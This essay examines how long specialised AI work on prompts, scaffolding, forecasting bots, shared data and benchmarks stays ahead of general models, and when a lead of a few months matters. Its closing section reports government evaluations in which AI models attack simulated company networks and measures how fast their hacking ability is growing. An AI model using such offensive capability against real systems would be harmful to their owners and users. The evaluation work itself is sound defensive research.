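Some evidence comes from a test that Ammann cites in the plan she wrote six months later. The model Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line program for biologists by itself, a job that would take a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. But the test involved ordinary programming, and the cancelled award was largely about proofs. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page is more relevant. There, ARIA invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, using AI to do more proof work than would otherwise be practical. So ARIA is acting as if general models with good tools can do much of the third job.

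There is less sign of the other three. Ammann still treats it as an open question how fast the approach can spread from cybersecurity to other kinds of engineering, and notes that how much AI agents can help depends on how reliable they are. Neither point suggests that a general model can yet describe a power grid well enough for an operator to trust the result.

By May 2026 the cancelled team would have been about five months into a two-year project. If general models could already do part of its work by then, ARIA was probably right to stop that part. If they still can't do the rest at the end of 2027, ARIA may have given up a real speed-up.

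### Finance, medicine and protein structure

In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg described BloombergGPT, a language model trained from scratch on financial documents and general text. Li, Chan and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's GPT-4 later that year. On questions that require calculations from company reports, GPT-4 got about 76 per cent right and BloombergGPT about 43 per cent. BloombergGPT was slightly better at picking out the names of people and organisations. But the specialised model never had a lead on the calculation questions, because OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks before Bloomberg published its paper.

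In medicine, application-specific work did produce a lead, but general models overtook it twice. Google's Med-PaLM 2, a model with extra medical training, scored 86.5 per cent on a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. In November 2023 Microsoft researchers raised GPT-4 to 90.2 per cent with Medprompt, which needed no extra training. Medprompt finds similar questions with worked answers, asks the model to reason step by step, and takes a vote among several attempts. Less than ten months after Medprompt came out, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason before it answers. The same Microsoft group tested it a year after Medprompt, and it scored 96.0 per cent without the method. Showing it worked answers made it do worse.

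Tests based on exam questions probably understate how long specialised work stays useful. A general model's training data includes many textbooks and similar questions, but much less about how a particular hospital records its patients.

More recent tests also show that elaborate scaffolding adds little in fields that model developers care about. A plain coding agent from Brilliantov and colleagues did better than published systems for machine learning engineering. They also changed the scaffolding one part at a time. Letting the model run its own code helped by far the most, and no addition after that produced a significant improvement. The share of competitions in which the agent won a medal fell from 56 to 45 per cent when they encouraged it to delegate work to helpers, and to 33 per cent when they ran three agents that could message one another. The plain agent also matched or beat every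 system they tried on NatureBench, a set of 40 open research tasks. They cite a similar result for software engineering, where 35 releases of scaffolding brought no significant gain with the model held constant.

Protein structure still looks like an exception. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold to predict how proteins fold, using a public archive of structures that laboratories had determined by experiment. In the 2024 round of CASP, the field's blind test, the strongest entries built on AlphaFold. A general model can run AlphaFold for a biologist, but the biologist still relies on the specialised system. Text-based models also get little training in placing thousands of atoms in space, so general models may take much longer to do this task well than they took to do well on medical exams.

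### What purpose-built forecasters add

AI forecasting is a better test than any of these because philanthropists such as Coefficient Giving funded it on purpose, and we can eventually check whose forecasts were accurate.

*FutureEval* (2026), from the forecasting platform Metaculus, describes two ways the platform compares AI forecasters. Metaculus gives the major models one fixed prompt and ranks them. It also runs tournaments in which developers enter their own bots for prize money. Metaculus enters its plain bots in those tournaments, so they face the same questions as the purpose-built ones.

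A plain bot gets a summary of the news and a short prompt with instructions to consider how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, and how each outcome might come about. A purpose-built bot does more. The one from the startup Cassi AI, for example, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for up-to-date information on each, and discards what is old or irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces the final forecast.

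Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) estimates how much this extra work helps. It uses the peer score, which compares a bot's forecasts with those of the other entrants and is above zero if the bot beat them on average. In the autumn 2025 tournament, the five best purpose-built bots scored 5 to 11 points more per question than their plain baseline. The best general models had been gaining about 0.9 points a month. At that rate, the bots' advantage equals between five and a half and twelve months of model progress, and Metaculus puts it at about nine months.

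This is the most direct estimate there is of how far specialised work can put an application ahead, but it is probably too high. Metaculus picked the five best bots after the results were in, and with dozens of entrants, some of the five were probably lucky as well as good.

The other weakness is the monthly rate, because models don't improve steadily at forecasting. In spring 2026 Metaculus ranked 65 of its plain bots against one another. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 8.6, and its o3, about eight months older, scored 8.5. GPT-5.1, slightly older than GPT-5.2, came first with 11.3. The margins of error are three or four points either way, and the scale isn't quite the one Metaculus used for the monthly rate. Still, if plain models can go eight months with little improvement, a five-point advantage could sometimes last much longer than the average rate suggests.

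"Nine months" also doesn't mean that a bot loses its advantage after nine months. Let g be the number of points that the specialised work adds, and r the number of points that plain models gain each month. The bot is then

g/r

months ahead. With g at 8 and r at 0.9, that is 8.9 months. If the developer never changes the underlying model, plain models catch up after 8.9 months. If the developer switches to each new model as it comes out, the bot stays 8.9 months ahead for as long as the same work still adds 8 points. If it adds only 4 points to the next generation, the lead falls to 4.4 months. The lifetime of the work therefore depends on how quickly g shrinks, and a single tournament can't reveal that.

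### How the gap has moved

The plain bots used to do remarkably well. Metaculus (2026), in its analysis of the spring tournament, lists where they finished:

| Tournament | High finish by a plain Metaculus bot |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 4th |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 6th |
| First quarter of 2025 | 1st |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 2nd |
| Autumn 2025 | 10th |
| Spring 2026 | Between 12th and 20th |

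Developers' switch to better models explains part of the apparent rise in the value of specialised work, which the overtaking view predicts should fall. In the early tournaments many developers used weak models, so a plain bot on the best model could beat most of their bots. By autumn 2025, 34 of the 39 developers who answered a survey were using a leading model. Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey* concludes that scaffolding makes a much larger difference once everyone uses one.

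Some of the spring gap may also come from newer models. None of the twelve best plain bots used a model newer than GPT-5.2, while some competitors used GPT-5.4, and the bots using GPT-5.4 tended to score higher.

Comparisons with people suggest that purpose-built bots improved faster than plain models. Metaculus compares a team of the best bots with a team of professional forecasters. The bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026, a gap small enough to be chance. They gained almost 19 points in about nine months, while plain models improving at 0.9 points a month would have gained only about 8. The two kinds of score aren't strictly comparable, and the first result was uncertain by more than 8 points either way. Even so, better general models probably don't account for the whole improvement.

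*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that the nine-month estimate of the gap was itself about nine months old, and reports that several people in the field thought it too low. The same blog's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November, puts the gap at about six months, with general models expected to match the best humans by the end of the year. It gives no calculation for the six-month figure, which is therefore weak evidence that the gap has narrowed.

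Specialists and model developers have similar scores on a second scoreboard, ForecastBench. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, three organisations had systems in July 2026 that were statistically level with superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. They were Cassi, a specialist, and xAI and Google DeepMind, which develop general models. Cassi ranked first, but the margins of error for many of the leading systems overlap substantially. The results show that model developers can compete in a specialised field when they choose to, but all three organisations could use tools and extra training, so it isn't clear how a model would have done without them. The comparison with humans is also dated, because the superforecasters last made forecasts for it in 2024.

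### Advice that did not hold up for long

If purpose-built bots have an advantage, the surveys of developers don't consistently show which part of the work produces it.

Among the winners in autumn 2025, those who kept their bots from claiming near-certainty tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.48, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). So did those who carefully worked out how often similar events had happened before (0.38). Half a year later, Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best* (2026) found correlations of −0.03 and 0.02 for the same two habits. The two surveys compared somewhat different groups of bots, but it looks as if the habits had either stopped helping or never helped.

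Metaculus tested 33 features from the spring survey, and none had a statistically significant link to the score after it corrected for the number of tests. With only about 40 bots in the sample, the analysis could easily have missed a useful feature.

Prompts have an uneven record too. Metaculus used an automated process to find a better prompt for GPT-4.1. The new prompt beat the old one when Metaculus scored both against the crowd's forecasts, but it did worse on real questions in autumn 2025, averaging 2.8 points per question against the old prompt's 4.7.

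Further training has mainly helped smaller models catch up. Several teams have trained open models on questions whose answers were already known. This made the models better forecasters, but Metaculus notes that none in the published papers matched the best general models of the time. In a later experiment, the British startup Mantic trained an open model to forecast as well as Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Such a model can be cheaper to run, and it can be useful in a group of models because it makes different mistakes. But it doesn't make a given level of accuracy available sooner if a general model has already reached it.

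### The bot that won the Metaculus Cup

People and bots also compete against each other in the seasonal Metaculus Cup. In spring 2026, a purpose-built bot from the startup Preseen came third, while a plain bot running Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd out of 1,130. In July, forecasters on Metaculus gave bots a 15 per cent chance of winning the summer Cup.

A bot won the forecasting contest on 5 September. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that Jeffrey Liang built it in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. His bot beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Two other bots came second and fifth.

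Liang's bot runs on the same kind of large language model as other AI products, though the article doesn't name the one he used. The developer of GreeneiBot2, which won the bots-only tournament in spring, says the bot sends each question to several commercial news and search services, has general models including GPT-5 work on the results, and combines multiple runs. Neither developer had to build a forecasting model from scratch, so both could benefit when OpenAI or another company released a better general model.

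Purpose-built bots still beat plain ones, but one person could build the best of them in about a month of full-time work, so the case for spending a lot on specialised work is weak. It also means that a single funder adds much less than the full gap between purpose-built and plain bots. In the spring tournament, GreeneiBot2 averaged 18.9 points and the runner-up 18.3. Without GreeneiBot2, the best available bot would have been 0.6 points worse, which is about three weeks of general progress at 0.9 points a month. A funder who started the whole field of AI forecasting could claim a larger contribution.

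One Cup is also a small sample, with only about fifty questions over four months, and the people who enter aren't necessarily the best in the world. In spring, ten professionals and the leading bots answered the same 99 questions, and nine of the professionals beat every bot.

Application-specific work may last longer on the kinds of forecast that officials need most. A minister deciding on a policy wants to know what will happen *if* the government adopts it. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on such conditional questions in about late 2025 and found it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts the blog consulted expected gradual improvement rather than a sudden jump. If they're right, a builder who focuses on conditional forecasts might stay ahead for longer than one who enters tournaments.

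### Gains measured in training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, looked for a measure that would work across many fields, not only forecasting. They studied "post-training enhancements", which include tools, prompts, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several answers, and further training on specialized data.

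Their measure is the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a developer trains a model with an amount of computing power C, and an enhancement then raises its score on some test. Let C′ be the amount that would have produced the same score without the enhancement. The gain is

C′/C.

A gain of 5 means that the enhancement helped as much as training with five times the compute. The researchers searched published papers for cases where a small model with an enhancement beat a bigger one without it, then estimated how much more compute the bigger one had used. They ran no experiments of their own. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to use a calculator and a search engine, beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much compute, so the gain was more than 20.

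Most of the gains in the summary are between 5 and 30, and a few are much higher. The further training usually cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training, though some techniques can make the model 100 or more times as expensive to run.

A gain in compute can be turned into time. If the compute behind the best models grows by a factor k each year, plain models need

ln G / ln k

years to make up a gain of G. With fourfold growth, a gain of 5 lasts 14 months and a gain of 30 lasts 29 months. Better training methods also get more out of each unit of compute. If the two together amount to tenfold growth, the figures drop to 8 and 18 months. These growth rates are illustrative.

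Even the lower figures are probably too high, because several of the comparisons show an old model catching up with a newer one. In one, GPT-3.5 with a scaffolding system called LATS beat plain GPT-4 on a programming test, for a gain of more than 10. But GPT-4 had been out for seven months when LATS appeared, so anyone who wanted that level of performance could already have had it. LATS also made about 80 times as many calls to its model. To create a lead, an enhancement has to improve the best model available, and Davidson and colleagues note that at least one of their techniques, learning from a stronger model's answers, can't do that. They also warn that the individual estimates are uncertain and that most enhancements help with only some tasks.

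General models now include much of what was on their list. Step-by-step reasoning, web browsing and calculator use were additions in 2023, and now they come with the model. Users still have the benefit, but the people who added these features early lost their advantage.

Newer work shows that scaffolding can still help weaker models a great deal. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger AI models wrote scaffolding for a small one, GPT-5.4-mini. The small model's average score over four benchmarks rose from 49 to 76 per cent, and all 57 attempts beat the same model without scaffolding. The best scaffolding helped more than switching to a much larger model without any. The paper doesn't convert this gain into training compute, so it can't directly update the 2023 estimate. It does show that AI can write useful scaffolding, which makes a team's early work on scaffolding easy to repeat.

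Some evidence also suggests that training can't absorb every kind of scaffolding. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) tested whether small models could learn to do alone what they could do with scaffolding, using nested brackets and Sokoban, a maze-like puzzle game. More data, a different format and longer training all failed to close the gap. The paper argues that a model may be able to carry out every step of a procedure but not the whole procedure. If that holds for large models, some scaffolding will stay useful through many generations. But the model's developer could ship such scaffolding with the model, and then everyone would have it.

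### A range for planning

A reasonable estimate is that prompts, scaffolding and light further training give an advantage over plain models for between zero and about 18 months, and the best-supported figure is six to nine months. Systems that learn from rare scientific data, as AlphaFold did, can stay ahead for years.

The evidence for these numbers is weak. The estimate of six to nine months covers only one field, and it relies on one organisation dividing one uncertain quantity by another and on one blog's impression a year later. The upper end depends on a 2023 survey and an assumed growth rate. Famous cases may also mislead, since people remember BloombergGPT largely because a general model beat it, while a specialised tool that quietly stays ahead inside one company attracts no such comparison. Nearly all of the evidence is about test scores, so it doesn't show how long an application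 would keep loyal users after a general model caught up.

A funder can still use the range to check a project's schedule. Suppose a team plans to spend twelve months building a tool on one fixed model, and expects its work to improve the tool as much as nine months of general model progress would. Plain models will have improved for twelve months by the time the team finishes, so the tool will be three months behind them when it launches.

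## Which kinds of work keep a lead from fading

Suppose a funder pays for a year of work on an application, gets it six months ahead of where it would otherwise be, and then stops paying. The lead may shrink, stay at six months or grow, depending on what the money bought. Prompts can lose their value when the next model comes out, while records of real negotiations might still help future models.

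### Three shapes of a lead

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes two ways to make progress come earlier. He defines them for the whole future of humanity, but the definitions also fit a single application. An *advancement* brings every later stage forward by the same amount of time. A *speed-up* makes progress faster from then on, so that people achieve in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010.

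With an advancement, the counterfactual speed-up s(t) is the same at every date. With a speed-up in Ord's narrower sense, an application improves γ times as fast as on its default path, and

s(t) = (γ − 1) × t,

so the lead widens for as long as the faster pace lasts.

A lead can also fade, as happens when others later do the same work or a better model makes it unnecessary.

A lead stays constant when the remaining steps, such as an inspectorate's year of testing, take a fixed time and a funder or builder starts them earlier. This works only if the application isn't also waiting for something they can't speed up, such as a better model.

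A lead grows when early work makes later work faster. Analysts who use a tool report its mistakes, the builders correct them, and the better tool attracts more analysts. But Ord suspects that most such gains would have come anyway. People invented farming independently in at least five parts of the world, for example. If a gain would have come anyway, finding it early only makes the faster pace start sooner. Suppose a good system for collecting users' reports makes a tool improve 10 per cent faster, and a competitor would have built such a system in two years. The lead would grow for about 22 months, then stay at 2.2 months.

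Ord also calculates that a constant lead is worth roughly as much in total as replacing a period at today's quality with an equally long period at the final quality. If a tool flags 50 of 100 known cases today and will flag 90 when the agency retires it, a constant three-month lead is worth as much as flagging 40 more cases for three months, whether the agency retires it in two years or in ten. A lead therefore needs to last only while the application would still be improving by default.

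### Two tests for lasting work

Lukas Finnveden, in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), expected that much of the work on using AI to find out what is true would stop mattering after a couple of years. He proposed that work meant to last should rely more on computation than on human knowledge, for the reasons in Sutton's essay. It should also avoid what other developers have huge incentives to build, such as agents that can work on a task for longer, because those developers will build it better.

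One project he favours is generating forecasting questions automatically. One AI system writes questions about what tomorrow's newspaper will report, another forecasts the answers, and a third reads the paper the next day and marks the forecasts. The project does well on the computation test because more computing power yields more questions, and developers can use the questions to train or test any later model.

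Finnveden worried mainly that the models of 2024 weren't quite good enough, so the same project might be much easier one model generation later. By 2026 the project also did less well on his other test. xAI and Google DeepMind had systems among the best on the ForecastBench scoreboard that July, so some model developers probably have their own reasons to produce such questions.

A hand-built prompting system does badly on both tests. For example, a forecasting system might make a model look up how often similar events have happened, list arguments on each side, and then adjust its estimate. That fixed order of steps builds in human knowledge about forecasting. Finnveden expected future systems to drop such fixed steps and move freely between considerations, though they would still look up past frequencies when that helped. Model developers are already building a replacement, because they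 train their models to plan their own work.

Events since then mostly fit his tests. In Metaculus's surveys, careful work on base rates was associated with higher scores in autumn 2025 but not six months later. ARIA likewise dropped specialised models in favour of tools that better models could use.

The tests are more useful for ruling out projects than for choosing them. Anything that turns computing power into better AI will also interest the companies with the most computing power, so few projects will pass both tests for long. The tests also don't cover work whose results aren't in the model itself, such as winning an agency's trust.

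### Data that later models can reuse

Biologists have deposited the structures of proteins and other large molecules in the Protein Data Bank since 1971. In October 2022 the archive held nearly 200,000 free-to-use structures from more than 60,000 contributors, according to *RCSB Protein Data Bank (RCSB.org)*. *PDBe and PDBe‐KB*, an article about the archive's European branch, gives an estimate of about $19 billion, or roughly $100,000 per structure, for determining them all again. It also says AlphaFold would have been impossible without the archive.

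The archive's data stayed useful as the models changed. *A Review of Deep Learning Methods for Antibodies* reports that Google DeepMind trained the first AlphaFold on 29,427 structures from the archive. DeepMind beat every other group in the 2018 round of CASP, with accurate structures for 24 of the 43 protein parts that had no known relative to use as a guide. It then changed the design for AlphaFold 2. It trained AlphaFold 3 on a copy of the archive from January 2023, according to *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*.

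A company might keep such data secret to protect its position. A funder who wants the application sooner should prefer open data, because every capable team can use it.

The archive cost little compared with the experiments, which biologists did for their own reasons. *FAIR data for optical tweezers experiments* lists the archive's budget as about $5 million a year and explains that journals and funders came to require researchers to deposit their data. An AI funder could copy that rule. For example, a foundation that supports peace talks could ask mediators to record their practice sessions and share them. But nobody knows how much later AlphaFold would have come without the archive, which was 47 years old when the first AlphaFold won.

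The main objection is that data may become easy to get later. DeepMind's public database of predicted protein structures grew from 300,000 in 2021 to over 214 million, according to *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database in 2024*. Anyone who had spent the years before 2021 determining the structures of ordinary proteins by experiment, just to make more structures available, would have seen predictions overtake much of that work.

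However, those predictions came from a model that had learned from the expensive data. *A practical guide to FAIR data management in the age of multi-OMICS and AI* notes that AlphaFold also often does poorly on kinds of protein that are rare in the data or vary a lot, such as antibodies. Cheap data replaced expensive data where the archive already held many examples, and helped much less elsewhere. Similarly, AI could generate any number of mock trade negotiations, but they would teach a model little about secret arms talks if no model had ever seen a record of one.

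This objection is weakest for data that AI can't help collect faster. Forethought therefore recommends starting now to collect human judgements and record researchers' discussions.

Finnveden gives forecasting research as an example. To learn which forecasting methods work best for AI, researchers could train a model only on old text and have it "predict" events that have already happened. They can't do this with people, who know how things turned out. An experiment on whether AI advice improves people's two-year forecasts takes two years whenever it begins, so starting six months earlier gives a constant six-month lead. Even the experiments on AI need early preparation, because dating web pages is surprisingly hard and a developer who wants to train a model on texts in date order has to decide to do so before a big training run starts.

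### Tests that developers compete on

Developers can also run every new model on an old benchmark. Finnveden expects benchmarks to bring longer-lived gains than most other work, because people keep trying to beat them. A benchmark stops being useful once the best systems reach the top score, so one that keeps getting new questions lasts longer. Forecasting tournaments have an endless supply of new questions, since their questions are about future events.

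It is harder to show that a benchmark changes what people build. CASP has run every two years for decades, and AlphaFold 2 won its round by a wide margin, according to *AI-Driven Deep Learning Techniques in Protein Structure Prediction*. But DeepMind might have built AlphaFold without CASP.

Forecasting offers better evidence that a benchmark can attract work. Dozens of developers have built bots for Metaculus's tournaments, and many of those bots probably wouldn't exist otherwise, because they have few other uses. Researchers have also written procedures specifically for the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles. But work done for a benchmark may be of little use outside it, and if the benchmark measures slightly the wrong thing, it harms the work of everyone who competes on it.

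A benchmark may also speed up AI in general. If a funder who wanted better tools for investigators published a test of month-long investigations, AI companies would probably train their general agents on it. For applications with such side effects, Forethought would weigh the benefit of getting the application earlier against the harm of having less time to prepare for advanced AI.

Finnveden hopes to limit the problem by favouring skills for understanding the world, such as forecasting and policy analysis, over skills for building technology. He thinks developers could advance the two separately, because building usually comes with quick feedback and precise mathematical models, while understanding depends more on combining messy evidence from many fields and correcting for political bias. He suspects that favouring understanding would make the world safer, but he isn't confident.

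His test about what others will build also helps here, because a skill that AI companies aren't already racing to improve is less likely to speed up their core research. If a company trains its next general model on the benchmark and that model outperforms every specialised tool, the funder has still succeeded, because users get the ability sooner.

### A promise to buy

In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to help buy vaccines against pneumococcus for poorer countries, where the bacterium was killing more than 700,000 young children a year. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, explain why pledging money in advance can help. A company has to pay for research and factories before it negotiates a price, and buyers can then push the price down towards the cost of making one more dose. A company that expects this will build too little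 or nothing.

The donors tied the money to capacity, because if they had only added a subsidy to each dose, a single supplier could have built a small factory and slowly collected the whole fund. Planners expected to need 200 million doses a year. A company that promised 30 million a year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 a dose, secured 30/200 of the fund, or $225 million. Pfizer and GSK both made that promise in 2010. The lead from such a scheme can outlast the subsidy, because the factories remain and the companies' contracts run until 2029.

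Kremer and colleagues estimated the effect by comparing the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine. Gavi, which funds vaccines for poorer countries, supported both at around the same time, but only the pneumococcal vaccine had the commitment. Its coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster. At the slower pace, those countries would have immunised 67 million fewer infants and lost over 12 million more years of healthy life.

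Kremer and colleagues, who helped design the commitment, concede that nobody has a valid comparison for what would have happened without it. An independent evaluation for Gavi credits the commitment with an important role but also points to other programmes and an early recommendation from the World Health Organization. Gavi's final evaluation adds that demand might have been high anyway, because the disease does so much harm. The commitment probably accounts for only part of the five years.

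The advance market commitment did little for research. A pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000, and two suitable new ones were already in late development when donors chose to target the disease. Neither evaluation found that the scheme had made new vaccines arrive sooner. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières argues in its *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) that the fund largely served as a subsidy for Pfizer and GSK, which received 82 per cent of it. The two companies built only the capacity they had promised, and shortages between 2012 and 2014 delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries.

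The economists reply that the vaccine cost only $83 per year of healthy life, so even a small chance of speeding up its adoption justified the scheme. That is a strong argument for this vaccine, but few AI applications have such well-measured benefits.

A funder might make a similar promise for AI by agreeing to pay for the first licences for a tool that finds illicit nuclear purchases in a blind test on real records. Software doesn't need factories, so the money would mostly have to cover development, security approval and support. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (2020), a formal model by the same three economists, finds that the best design for such a promise depends on how far the product is from completion.

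Kremer and colleagues see more reason to make users pay a small share when a product is still far off, so that donors don't buy something nobody wants. They imagine a malaria vaccine that becomes pointless because genetic engineering has wiped out the mosquitoes. Requiring users to pay a share would also give an AI funder some protection if a general model overtook the specialized tool it was funding. Agencies wouldn't pay their share for the tool if a general model could already do the job, and the funder would keep its money.

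A funder could lower the reward over time to avoid paying for a tool that would have come anyway. Suppose it expects the tool to arrive in month 24 without a reward. It could offer $3 million for a tool that arrives by month 12 and subtract $250,000 for each month after that, so that a tool arriving in month 24 earns nothing. But this depends on a good estimate of when the tool would arrive without the reward. If it would have arrived in month 15 anyway, the funder could pay $2.25 million without getting it any sooner.

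### Early users and trust

An agency that has trained its staff on one tool won't switch as soon as an equally good one appears. Forethought expects such incumbency effects to make early improvements to these tools last. Forethought doesn't measure how long, but a rough calculation for forecasting gives an idea.

Suppose an agency relies on a forecasting tool with a good record, and a newcomer has a better one. The newcomer's error score is lower by 0.02 on average, but the difference between the tools typically varies by 0.15 from one question to the next. For the average difference to be twice its standard error, which is a common standard of proof, the newcomer needs

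(2 × 0.15 / 0.02)² = 225

questions. If 50 relevant questions come due each quarter, that takes more than 13 months. Automatically generated questions would shorten the wait, which is good for users but bad for the older tool's lead.

There may be no agreed way to measure how well a tool judges whether news stories are misleading, so a better newcomer might never be able to prove that it is better. Forethought uses the term *trust lock-in* for the danger that people come to rely on a tool that doesn't deserve their trust, and that its answers then steer them away from alternatives. A company has a commercial reason to design a tool this way, and a political group might do so to manipulate people.

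A mediocre early tool can delay the adoption of a better one. Suppose an agency adopts a tool in January that flags 60 of 100 known cases. Otherwise, it would have waited until July and adopted one that flags 75. If it keeps the early tool for three years, it is better off for six months and worse off for two and a half years. But Forethought warns that if people who worry about lock-in hold back, builders who worry less will get the advantage of being first.

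Its main remedy is to make tools auditable, so that outsiders can check how a tool reached its answers and settle disputes about which tools to trust. It also suggests that small organisations with good motives test tools in public instead of building their own, which costs less and gives large companies a reason to improve theirs. An agency can protect itself by buying a tool one year at a time and comparing it with rivals before renewing. Such precautions shorten the lead of any tool whose only advantage is that it came first.

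### Prototypes that bring in other investors

A prototype can bring an application forward even if everyone soon throws the prototype away. Suppose a company would have started work on a treaty-monitoring tool in January 2029, but starts in June 2028 after seeing a rough version. The tool could arrive seven months sooner, even if it shares no code with the prototype. Finnveden thinks speeding up an application this way is much easier than building something that lasts, because the methods don't have to work with later models. A prompting system that fails both of his tests might still be worth a few weeks' work as a demonstration.

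The vaccine scheme had an effect of this kind. According to Gavi's earlier evaluation, the scheme proved that there would be a large market in poorer countries, which encouraged existing suppliers to develop multi-dose vials for it. These vials helped lower the cost of each dose. The energy grants Howell studied also seem to have attracted investors by paying for prototypes.

A prototype won't attract investors who already believe the tool works but have other doubts. If a company doubts that ministries will pay for the tool, a better demonstration won't help, but a signed order might. Finnveden is also unsure whether demonstrations in one field persuade anyone, since decision-makers may go by their general impression of how clever the latest models are.

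Human forecasting never caught on widely, even though many of its habits are useful, which is a discouraging precedent for AI forecasting. Finnveden guesses that these habits weren't useful enough for newcomers to outcompete experienced professionals, and that professions change slowly. He expects AI forecasting to spread more easily because AI developers are already used to measuring performance in numbers, and because AI will eventually have many other advantages over human experts.

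A prototype can also come too early. If today's models make it unreliable, a ministry that sees it fail may not want to see the next version. Finnveden leans towards improving such tools elsewhere before offering them to governments. He is keener to involve AI companies early, because they will have the best models first and outside teams may eventually be unable to compete. A builder who shows a prototype to one of those companies may lose the project to it, but that would suit a funder who only wants the tool sooner.

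## When a lead of a few months matters

A prototype that gets an AI company interested might bring the finished tool forward by two or three months. With most software that hardly matters, because users only get a somewhat better product for a short while. But Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think it can matter a great deal in two situations. One is a critical period, when people have to make decisions they can't easily reverse and the tool would help them. The other is when a protective technology needs to arrive before a dangerous one. Forethought points out that a small speed-up could change which arrives first.

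### Having the tool in time

Some critical periods are known in advance. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham has promised to put AI at the top of the agenda and hopes for a global agreement. Software that could check whether countries were keeping to such an agreement would be very useful during the talks, but of little use if it arrived a month after they had failed for lack of trust. Any benefit it brought to the talks would remain even if others had caught up with its builders by 2028.

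Vaintrob told Moorhouse that even a boost that lasts only from one major model release to the next could be very valuable. A tool can also speed up its successors before it becomes obsolete. Better forecasting tools, for example, could help people collect data or automate forecasting research sooner.

It is hard to predict when most crises will begin. Suppose a crisis is equally likely to begin at any time in the next five years, and a funder makes a useful tool available two months early. The chance that the crisis begins in those two months is 2/60, or about 3 per cent. If the crisis lasts six months, the chance that it overlaps with those two months is about 13 per cent, although the lead then adds at most two months of use. A short lead will probably be wasted if the funder can't predict when the tool will be needed, but it may still be worth paying for if the crisis would be bad enough.

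### Getting the protection first

A simple model shows how much a speed-up changes the order of two technologies. Let G be the number of months by which the protection arrives before the danger, so that G is negative if the protection is late. Nobody knows G in advance. If it follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, a speed-up of s months raises the chance that the protection comes first to

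Φ((m + s)/σ),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x.

If a protection is expected to arrive just when it is needed, with a standard deviation of 12 months, a three-month speed-up raises the chance that it arrives in time from 50 to 60 per cent. If it is expected to arrive 12 months late, the same speed-up raises the chance from 16 to 23 per cent.

The result depends heavily on σ. The same speed-up raises an even chance to 84 per cent if σ is 3 months, but only to 53 per cent if σ is 36 months. The same general models often make both the protection and the danger possible, so the two dates tend to move together. A funder can therefore be very unsure when either technology will arrive and still have a fair idea of how far apart they will be. If each date has a standard deviation of 24 months and the two are unrelated, the gap between them has a standard deviation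 of 34 months. With a correlation of 0.875, it falls to 12 months.

A month without protection is better than a year, so the model also estimates the expected months of exposure, counting zero whenever the protection comes first. A three-month speed-up cuts expected exposure from 4.8 months to 3.4 if the expected gap is zero, and from 13.0 months to 10.6 if the protection is expected 12 months late. In the second case, the speed-up is less likely to change which comes first, but it removes more months of exposure. Someone who considers only the order would therefore give up too early on protections that are running late.

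In these figures, a protection works from the day it arrives, but in practice people have to adopt it first. Suppose the two technologies are expected at the same time, and defenders need nine months to put theirs to use while attackers can start at once. The protection then has a 23 per cent chance of being in use before attackers start. Saving a month on adoption improves those odds as much as saving a month on development, and may be cheaper.

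The calculation also assumes that the protection and the danger are different things. If attackers can use the same tool, finishing it three months sooner brings both dates forward equally and leaves G unchanged. The defenders then gain only if they get access first.

### Cyber defence in 2026

Software that finds security flaws is useful to both sides, and in 2026 AI developers tried giving it to defenders first.

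They had little time because AI models were quickly getting better at hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimates how long a hacking task can take a human expert before a model's success rate drops below 80 per cent. Its estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, according to its report *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. The test could no longer measure them properly, since it had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

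AISI also builds simulated company networks for models to attack. In the spring, a version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a weakly defended network in 6 of 10 attempts. Another network, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol never got through it, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours to solve the test, which AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing.

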